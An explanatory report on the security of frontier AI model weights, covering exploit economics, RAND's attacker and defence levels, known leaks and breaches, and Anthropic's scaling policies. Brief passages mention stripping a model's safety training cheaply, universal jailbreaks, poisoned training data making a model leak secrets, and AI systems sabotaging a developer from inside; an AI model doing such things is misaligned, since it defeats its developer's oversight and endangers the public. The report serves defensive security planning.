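# Falling exploit costs and the security of frontier AI model weights

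## Model weights, software flaws and exploits

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, has billions of them, and the biggest models probably have trillions. Training adjusts these numbers on thousands of specialised chips until the model's output is good. The finished weights are stored in files. Anyone who has the files, knows the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and has access to enough suitable chips can run the model. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models, usually called frontier models, to themselves and sell access over the internet. A customer sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back, but never receives the weights.

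Security planners at these companies have to ask which people or governments might try to steal the files and how much they could spend.

### Why weights are worth stealing

The most obvious motive for stealing weights is money. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of spending. A rival who wants to reproduce a model from scratch needs the chips, the training data and the research know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that rate, GPT-4's training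 budget would pay for about 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that newer ones would hardly close it.

Stealing a model's weights also lets the thief avoid the developer's safeguards. Some of these operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, logs, and staff who close suspicious accounts, and they are not copied with the weights. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects early experiments on this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 Meta model, for less than $200 of computing, though that figure is specific to its time and to one fairly weak model. Another group removed protections from a closed model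 through the developer's customisation service, so keeping weights secret is not a complete defence. A developer can shut down such a service, but it cannot control a copy on somebody else's computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that a stolen copy may run with no safeguards at all.

A developer cannot revoke a stolen copy of its model weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the copy works without any contact with the developer. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time. If the thief posts the files online, other people will copy them again within hours. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The damage lessens as newer models overtake the stolen one, but this helps much less if the concern is misuse rather than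 competition.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than AI companies' other secrets. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites. The weights are enormous, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. But many people and programs use them all day, and paying customers expect the model to be online at every hour, so its owner cannot simply keep the weights on machines with no outside connection.

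### Flaws, exploits and the trade in them

The terms for computer break-ins are easier to follow when applied to a building. In this example, an office building has electronic locks, and somebody wants to copy a roomful of old ledgers in the basement.

The software in the front-door lock contains a mistake that, in some rare circumstance, makes the lock open for a card it should refuse. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. It does no harm on its own, and the door may work for years without trouble. An *exploit* is the tool that uses the flaw to gain access, such as a doctored card that opens the door or, in computing, a piece of working code. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit that works every time are separate jobs with separate costs, and many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit.

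A single exploit may get an attacker past only one layer of a system's defences. The other layers have different flaws, so the attacker needs an exploit for each and has to use them in the right order. This is called an *exploit chain*. Phones, web browsers and cloud services are deliberately built in layers so that breaking one does not expose everything behind it. This layering also makes chains expensive, because every exploit has to work and fixing any one of the flaws can stop the whole chain from working.

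A software flaw is a *zero-day* while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Even an administrator who installs every update has no fix for it. When the maker finds out, it can issue a *patch*, a corrected version of the software, which each organization then has to install. Once the flaw is public, it is an *n-day*, where n is the number of days since it became public. N-days remain useful to attackers, including those who can't find new flaws themselves, because administrators are busy, some machines never get the patch, and the announcement of a patch alerts attackers as well as administrators.

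A person who finds a flaw can often sell it. The manufacturer may offer a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting the flaw privately so that it can issue a patch. An *exploit broker* buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. The broker's customers need the manufacturer to stay unaware of the flaw so that the exploit keeps working, but they cannot ensure this. Another researcher may find the same flaw independently, which is known as *rediscovery*. If that researcher reports it, the expensive exploit stops working on every system that installs the patch.

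Until then the card opens every building with that lock. The first break-in carries the whole cost of finding the flaw and making the card, while the next costs little more than the trip there. Economists call the cost of one more break-in the *marginal cost*, and for a well-equipped intruder it can be a small fraction of what the equipment cost to develop. It is never quite zero, because each break-in gives a guard another chance to notice something odd and call the manufacturer.

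### The stages of a theft

Stealing model weights takes more than breaking into a company's systems. After gaining a foothold, the attacker has to reach a machine or an account that can read the weights, and then move the data out, a step called *exfiltration*. This last step involves copying a large amount of data without being noticed.

Exploits are useful mainly for getting in and for reaching the weights, and attackers have other ways to do both. An attacker with an employee's password or cooperation may not need a software flaw, just as the intruder in the office building could borrow a card from a careless tenant, bribe the night porter or take a job with the cleaning company. Each distinct way of getting closer to the goal is an *attack vector*, and all the points where someone could try one make up the *attack surface*.

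The size of model weights makes them harder to exfiltrate. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An exploit might help an attacker evade traffic monitoring, but it does not reduce the amount of data the attacker must copy.

A fall in the price of exploits would therefore not reduce the price of a theft by the same proportion. Some stages would become cheaper, but the attacker would still need about as much money for bribes and about as much time, and would still have two terabytes of data to copy out. The effect depends on what was holding a given attacker back. Cheaper exploits may change little for a criminal group that already has a helpful insider, but they could change a great deal for a group that lacked only a way in.

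### What has actually been stolen

As of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. Both statements can be true because weights can leak without a break-in. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the copy seems to have come from somebody with permission to hold it, and in that case fixing software flaws would not have prevented the leak.

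The closest thing to a confirmed theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. It had two breaches in October. In the one it discovered on October 6, intruders used the company's internal credentials to access customer accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that in the other, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and used it on October 24 to reach Fireworks' development machines. On November 9 the company confirmed that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. *Fireworks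 AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), from the Chinese news site DoNews, is more specific and lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data that the intruders accessed.

This is a real compromise of weights, so the finding of December 2025 now needs qualifying. But it is much less serious than the event that security planners fear. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers of a hosting firm, and much of that firm's business is in models whose weights are public. Notion, a maker of workplace software, had used Fireworks to serve models of this kind. The accounts of the breaches describe misused credentials and a compromised supplier. They do not mention a zero-day, but they also do not explain how the attackers got into the supplier. By early December 2026, no theft of a finished frontier model from one of the leading developers had become public.

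The Fireworks intruders may not have cared much about weights. Greig describes the group behind the first breach as financially motivated, and Fireworks places both breaches in a wave of attacks that Google's security staff call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it, leaving the company with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. Reselling access is an easier way to make money quickly than stealing terabytes of weights and finding the chips to run them.

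*Distillation* is also easy to confuse with theft of weights. A developer puts many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without obtaining the original weights. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this. It reports that they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, with large savings in development time and training costs. It seems at least as reasonable to treat this as evidence of strong demand for the American models as to treat it as a reason to worry less about theft, even though distillation delivers part of the benefit for the price of some subscriptions. Distillation also works only on models that answer questions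 from outside, so a rival who wants a model that its developer keeps for internal use needs another way to get it.

The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. A competent intelligence service that copied a frontier model would want to keep it secret, and the victim might not notice, because its own files would still be there. Newspapers mostly report cases where somebody posts the files or a criminal gang runs up a bill. A quiet theft that uses an expensive exploit chain is the least likely to become public. Planners have therefore not seen most of the attackers they must consider, and they assess them largely by what each type can afford.

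Plans for protecting model weights assume that only rich and skilled attackers have strong exploits, because those exploits are expensive. AI may soon make them cheap, so it matters which of the protections would still work.

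## Attacker budgets and the five security levels

The usual way of sorting these attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report meant to give AI companies and governments a shared vocabulary. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. Such policies often named the kind of attacker a model should be safe from, but RAND thought they did not yet contain concrete plans for stopping that attacker. The report, written by five people from RAND and one from the security firm Pattern Labs, proposed two matching scales, one for attacks and one for defences.

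### Five classes of attack

The scale for attacks has five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, which grade operations rather than people or countries. A skilled hacking group may count as only OC1 or OC2 when it sweeps the internet for easy victims, and a government capable of an OC5 operation will run most of its operations at OC4. In the table, "infrastructure" means the servers, accounts and tools the attacker already has.

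| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Access and privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million, far less for an insider | Major, far less for an insider | None for outsiders, significant for an insider |
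| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | State resources, as for OC4, with access developed over decades |

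The names of the classes are only examples. RAND says the definition takes precedence where the two disagree, so a criminal gang with 100 people, $10 million and a government's protection belongs in OC4. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum, and an attacker with a budget between $10,000 and $1 million may fit neither OC2 nor OC3 well.

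The budgets apply to one specific operation, so they leave out tools and servers from earlier work, but RAND does not state whether they include wages. An OC4 operation could spend its full $10 million on exploits if wages are excluded. If they are included, paying its 100 people $100,000 each for the year would leave almost nothing for exploits. Any argument about which exploits an attacker can afford on its budget therefore depends on whether wages are included.

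The classes also differ in frequency. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. A company with a valuable model should therefore expect most state espionage against it to be OC4.

### Five levels of defence

The scale for defences mirrors the scale for attacks. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateur attempts, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional opportunistic efforts. SL3 is aimed at stopping crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state institutions. The definition of SL5 is more tentative and describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build such a system.

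RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures it estimates to be the minimum for that level. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND offers them as a rough calibration tool and warns against treating them as a compliance standard.

The warning matters because a level's benchmark can become outdated. SL3 is defined by the attacker it stops, while its benchmark is a list of security measures that experts thought sufficient in 2024. If a syndicate with $1 million becomes more capable and the list stays the same, a company can complete every item and no longer be at SL3.

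### From interviews to scores

RAND based the scheme mainly on interviews with 32 experts (its concluding chapter gives the number as 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

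The authors drew up a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories, using the experts' help and a review of published sources. One category, running unauthorised code, contains most of the vectors that rely on software flaws. The others cover stolen credentials, weaknesses in the access control system, ways around that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data such as wiretaps, physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Most vectors are on the list because their use in the real world has been documented. A few are there because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts testified to cases that are not public.

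The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes. They used a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND showed them tentative scores, collected corrections over several rounds and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not strict averages. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It overruled experts only where the evidence contradicted them, for example when somebody called an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out several times.

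These are the scores for the vectors that depend most directly on software flaws:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws that the maker has not fully patched | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
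| Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Even an amateur has a 40–60 percent chance of some success exploiting a flaw that the victim could have patched. For individual zero-days, the large increase in the chance of success comes between OC2 and OC3, from 20–40 percent to 60–80 percent. This fits the budgets, since RAND quotes market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, and an OC2 attacker would have to spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest. For zero-days at scale, the large increase comes between OC3 (crime syndicates) and OC4 (states).

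RAND lists zero-days at scale separately because a large supply changes what a defender needs. Monitoring software and a few layers of defense can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can get past them. RAND expects capable states to have that many because they can learn of flaws that others have found. Its examples include a Chinese law under which the state learns of zero-days before the software's maker does, and the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

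In the table, both OC3 and OC4 score higher on individual zero-days than on flaws that are already public but only partly patched. This looks odd, because public flaws should be easier to find. RAND does not comment on it. A likely reason is that an attack works only if the victim has the flaw, and an attacker looking for a zero-day can choose software that the victim uses.

### What a score assumes

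RAND's scores are for attacks on an average technology company with widely available protections, equivalent to SL1. A score of 4 is therefore not the chance of success against Google or Anthropic. This baseline makes sense because RAND uses the scores to show which attacks need a countermeasure, so the countermeasure can't already be in place. The exception is an attack aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, where RAND assumes that the victim has that defence.

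An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain before the theft. Breaking into a random office computer with no useful permissions does not count. A score of 5 for zero-days in the OC5 column therefore does not measure how likely an OC5 operation is to steal the weights.

Each score combines three conditions: the flaw exists in the victim's system, the attacker is able to exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so given the cost and the risk. The price of exploits therefore affects the scores through both ability and willingness, but nobody can tell from a given score how much is due to price.

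The scores describe what was feasible in mid-2024, when RAND wrote them. RAND put an asterisk on seven vectors where it thought the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. They are social engineering (tricking people into helping), password cracking and all five of the AI-specific vectors, including the discovery of flaws in AI developers' own specialised machine-learning software. None of the four vectors for running unauthorised code has an asterisk, so RAND gave no such warning about zero-days in general.

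### From scores to levels

A countermeasure against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. OC1 scores 1 on individual zero-days and OC2 scores 2, so protection against individual zero-days starts at SL2. Protection against zero-days at scale starts at SL3, because OC3 is the first class to score 2. Countermeasures against candidate placement, in which a spy service trains its own agent to get hired by the company, start at SL4 because OC4 is the first class to score above 1.

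Applied to all 38 vectors, the rule gives the following starting levels.

| Level where protection starts | Number of vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Unpatched known flaws |
| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribes |
| SL4 | 8 | Candidate placement |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover of the site |

Twenty-nine of the 38 vectors thus already apply at SL3, including every one in the table of scores above that relies on a software flaw. (RAND counts eight vectors that only OC4 or OC5 can use, but its scores give nine, probably because the count leaves out the military takeover.) No new kind of exploit appears at SL4, but the number an attacker has and their likelihood of working do change. Neither affects the rule's result once a score has passed 1. RAND dealt with this by judgement, adjusting the benchmarks in further rounds with the experts. It justifies the extra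 layers of defence at SL4 partly by the attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days.

The cut-off at 1 also doesn't account for the number of attempts, although RAND points out that many attempts raise the overall chance of success. RAND treats a vector with a score of 1 as probably infeasible, but that score covers chances of up to 20 percent for a single operation. If the chance were 10 percent and ten groups tried independently, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. This simplification was perhaps tolerable in 2024 for amateurs using zero-days, because few amateurs had any, but it becomes less tolerable if many more people can try.

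### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes. Their opinions varied much more on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND singles out direct access to zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks as vectors that drew especially many differing opinions. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers data from traces that a working computer gives off, such as radio emissions or sound.

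This second disagreement makes the scheme harder to use for thinking about cheap exploits. Of the four scores for running unauthorised code, the score for zero-days at scale separates criminals from states most sharply, but the experts were also least sure of it. Most of them agreed that the uncertainty about the AI-specific vectors was large.

The experts disagreed more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that if the scores are wrong, they are too low, partly because many of the national security experts reported that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

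### Money, skill and state privileges

The scheme's definitions involve at least three separate attacker resources, although people who use it often rank attackers in tiers as if there were only one. Money pays for exploits, servers and bribes. Skill lets a team find flaws that nobody sells and combine them without getting caught. State privileges are things a private group can hardly buy at any price, such as immunity from arrest at home, the power to tap a country's communications, or a law that makes researchers hand over the flaws they find.

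RAND acknowledges that it reduced these and other factors to a single scale. By definition, each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, so an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another fits none of them. Readers who face such an attacker are supposed to pick the closest class and adjust.

Such attackers are not rare, and some appear in RAND's own examples. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had an iPhone exploit that let its clients spy on people for years. It was a private firm with skills like an intelligence agency's. North Korea, by contrast, can give its hackers all the legal cover of a state, but RAND cites an allegation that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. One OC5 operation at the full budget of $1 billion would cost more than that, though North Korea could spread the cost over several years.

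The three also respond differently to a fall in the cost of exploits. Cheaper exploits let an attacker buy more with the same money, and tools that find flaws automatically can replace some skill. Neither provides legal cover or access to a telephone network. Eavesdropping and wiretaps score 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the same as zero-days at scale, but the reasons for the gap are probably different. A syndicate can't get the privileges it would need to tap communications as a state does. To match a state's stock of zero-days, it would need only the zero-days themselves, which are equally dangerous to the defender whether the attacker got them through a law, a purchase or its own search.

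### The insider in OC3

The single scale fits insiders worst. A senior researcher at an AI company with a grudge, a few thousand dollars and no hacking experience would belong in OC1 or OC2 based on money and hacking skill. But RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside criminal groups with ten professionals and $1 million, because insiders start with access that the criminals would have to gain.

RAND says it grouped insiders with syndicates in OC3 because it found that a company has to invest about as much to protect itself well against one as against the other. The measures overlap only partly, and the SL3 benchmark includes both sets. This grouping is reasonable for a company planning its spending, but it means that OC3 is defined partly by defenders' costs, while the other classes describe what attackers have.

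It also makes the OC3 scores harder to interpret. For each vector, RAND gives the score of the member of the class that is best at it. The 4 for individual zero-days presumably reflects the syndicates' ability, and the 5 for expanding one's access inside a system may well partly reflect that of insiders. Together the scores describe an attacker with a syndicate's exploits and an insider's permissions, who would be more dangerous than either alone. A company can't tell from the OC3 column what to expect from an insider acting without help.

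A company that announces SL2 security is not claiming to be protected against its own staff, because SL2 leaves out insiders entirely. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

OC3 includes both insiders who can already copy the weights and employees who don't have permission to access them. Cheaper exploits would help only the second group, since one working exploit might give them that access.

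### The same classes in 2026

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework from model weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It reproduces the 2024 definitions of all five attacker classes, with the same staffing and budgets, from $1,000 to $1 billion. It also keeps the five security levels and adds new lists of measures for protecting know-how to those for weights.

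The list of attack vectors now has 44 entries in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to know-how, such as drawing secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation. The list no longer has a separate entry for zero-days at scale, so individual zero-days are the only entry for unknown flaws under unauthorised code. For these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 price range of $10,000 to $2.5 million. They had experts rate the vectors again, this time for the theft of know-how, but the report contains no new table of scores. The appendix it cites for the scores is about dividing secrets between teams.

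The 2026 report discusses AI mainly as a possible source of leaks inside the company. A coding assistant with access to all of a developer's code might reveal a secret technique to an employee who should not see it, or an adversary might tamper with training data so that a model later passes on secrets. The closest Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come to discussing attackers who use AI is a label for "agentic-based attacks" in the scheme they used to sort their interview notes. They do not discuss whether AI changes what an operation with $1,000 or $1 million can do.

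The gap is understandable. The experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, more than a year before Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on July 20, 2026. Exploits were also less central to the experts' subject, because a valuable idea can leak in a short conversation, and they worried most about spies and careless talk.

But less than four weeks earlier, other RAND researchers had published a finding that bears directly on the classes. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than 2025's language models had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from using AI for such tasks, and its participants had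 almost never solved the harder ones.

The class definitions can stay the same despite this finding, since an operation with one person, a few days and $1,000 is still OC1 whatever software that person uses. The scores are more likely to need revision. OC1's score of 1 for individual zero-days was an estimate of what such a person could do in 2024, and it is why protection against zero-days starts at SL2.

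## Which attackers the labs promise to stop

An AI developer decides for itself which attackers its security should stop. It usually publishes the decision in a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that ties safeguards, including security, to what its models can do. The developer commits to stopping more capable attackers as its models gain more dangerous abilities.

Anthropic has described its attackers more explicitly than the other labs have. It has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, many times since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists attackers in detail. Before *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned some of its own security requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

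### The attackers on Anthropic's 2025 list

In version 2.2, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards. ASL-2 security was supposed to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed ASL-3 security once Anthropic could no longer rule out that it could either significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

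The ASL-4 security standard was meant to protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic required at least this level of security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and expected to require it for one that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had not yet published what ASL-4 would involve.

For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then named the attackers it meant.

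| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope for ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel attack chains or compromised insiders |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attack chains using zero-days |
| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it |
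| Employees without such access | Insiders working for a state |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques and no novel attack chains | |

Anthropic used the term "novel attack chain" to separate the state operations it promised to stop from those it did not. The term presumably means a chain the attackers worked out themselves, rather than a method defenders have already seen.

Anthropic left the strongest outsiders out of its promise because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because of doubts about whether it could stop them. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can help undergraduates. The testers were to assume that thieves might get the weights, so they had to examine versions of the model without its safety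 training and allow for improvements a thief could make later.

This reasoning works as long as the groups that can build zero-day chains also have their own scientists. Cheap exploits could give groups without scientists the same ability. Suppose an eight-person criminal gang with no government backing uses AI to find and combine several unknown flaws. It would have the excluded groups' attacking ability but none of their other expertise, and it would gain a lot from stealing the model. By the policy's logic, Anthropic should want to stop this gang.

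Read literally, Anthropic's promise covers criminal hackers who can build exploit chains but lack state-level resources or backing, because it excludes only non-state groups that have both. The promise would therefore become much harder to keep if falling costs let more criminals build such chains, even if its wording stayed the same.

For state programmes, by contrast, cheaper exploits could reduce what Anthropic's promise covers. Anthropic included these programmes only when they use broad techniques, which it explained as "not novel attack chains". If AI made new chains so cheap that a state could use them against thousands of companies at once, the campaign would be both broad and novel, and Anthropic could reasonably treat it as out of scope.

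Version 2.2 also lists one kind of model ability, cyber operations, that Anthropic was watching but had not tied to any security level. The first example is "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". Anthropic was thus considering that its own models might provide the ability that then distinguished the attackers it had excluded, though the main text does not connect the two. Anthropic said it had set no threshold for such abilities because defenders might use them too, so a higher standard might be unnecessary.

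### How binding the 2025 promise was

Anthropic said that if a model needed ASL-3 security and did not have it, the company would take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

To show that it had reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to write a report covering its analysis of likely attacks, its controls and its plans for audits by independent experts. The report also had to explain how outside partners' machines would meet the standard, which was sensible because the Fireworks intruders got in through a cloud provider. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or closely related work.

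The planned controls fit the list of attackers fairly well. Anthropic (2026) still lists the measures it was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024 on the policy's web page, and labels them non-binding. Under several of these measures, staff would watch for newly disclosed flaws, install patches quickly and restrict any device that fell behind on patches. These steps do a lot against an attacker who relies on n-days but nothing against a zero-day. Other measures, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights or planting fake weights to expose intruders, do not depend on the lab knowing about the flaw.

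Version 2.2 has two provisions that could have kept the promise up to date as attackers improved. Anthropic said it should "specify our plans for revising the resulting threat model over time", where a threat model is an account of who might attack and how. It also had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Either provision could have led Anthropic to notice that criminals had acquired zero-days, but neither committed it to a particular response, such as raising the security level or moving a group from one side of the list to the other.

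Still, the promise was to achieve a result. Anthropic had moved in that direction with version 2.0 in October 2024, when it replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with less prescriptive ones. If a company promises to be highly protected against organised crime and reads its policy honestly, it has to improve its defences as those criminals become more capable. It could keep a promise to install certain controls even after attackers learned to get past them.

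### Employees with access to the weights

The exclusion of employees with access was new in version 2.2. Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic describes the change on its web page as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, so the word is slightly misleading. An engineer who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider even if they know nothing about hacking. A talented hacker in another department without such access poses only a "basic" insider risk, which ASL-3 still covers.

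Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two abilities that trigger ASL-3. It thought the danger from weapons help comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the level of risk much. It said the danger from automated research was mostly that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which generally does not require stealing weights.

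The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks because one employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot fix this afterwards as it can fix a jailbreak. Meta's LLaMA spread this way, apparently from someone with authorized access. Limiting access to a few employees reduces the chance of theft, but a spy or extortionist needs only one of them to cooperate.

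ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders who can already access the weights. The two are harder to compare on state attackers. Anthropic put some untargeted state operations in scope, and RAND would probably rate many of those as OC3 or lower, because it classifies operations, not countries.

On May 22, 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under the policy. The accompanying report described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard Anthropic activated was narrower than the one in force until May 14, and it may well have clarified the footnote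 because it would soon have to comply with it.

If cheap exploits let a hacker in another department of the company reach the weights without permission, then some of the "basic" insiders Anthropic promises to stop can do almost as much as the insiders it excluded from that promise.

### From requirements to recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and replaced the policy's whole structure. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. It hopes to advance the second set through example, research and lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

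Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

As of version 3.4, three of the policy's four thresholds bear on the theft of weights. (The fourth is about AI systems that might carry out sabotage.)

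| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that use or theft of the model will not make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
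| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses | The same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers, probably with security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete research projects on new kinds of security, and log and analyse all critical AI development work | The same argument for attackers backed by top-tier states, again roughly at SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest level of access |

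The difference between the last two columns is largest for the more dangerous models. For a model that could replace rare weapons experts, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to stop most standard operations by leading states. For its own such models, it plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, a standard that did not cover any state targeting the company. Anthropic has not promised to do more than that, though it may do much more.

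The 2025 version required security against state-level thieves for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic thought it might need to go further. That requirement is now a recommendation. The company's plan for such models includes "moonshot" research into protection from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic commits to funding and finishing this research, but not to having the protection in place when such a model arrives. On April 2, 2026, it reported that it had launched the planned projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

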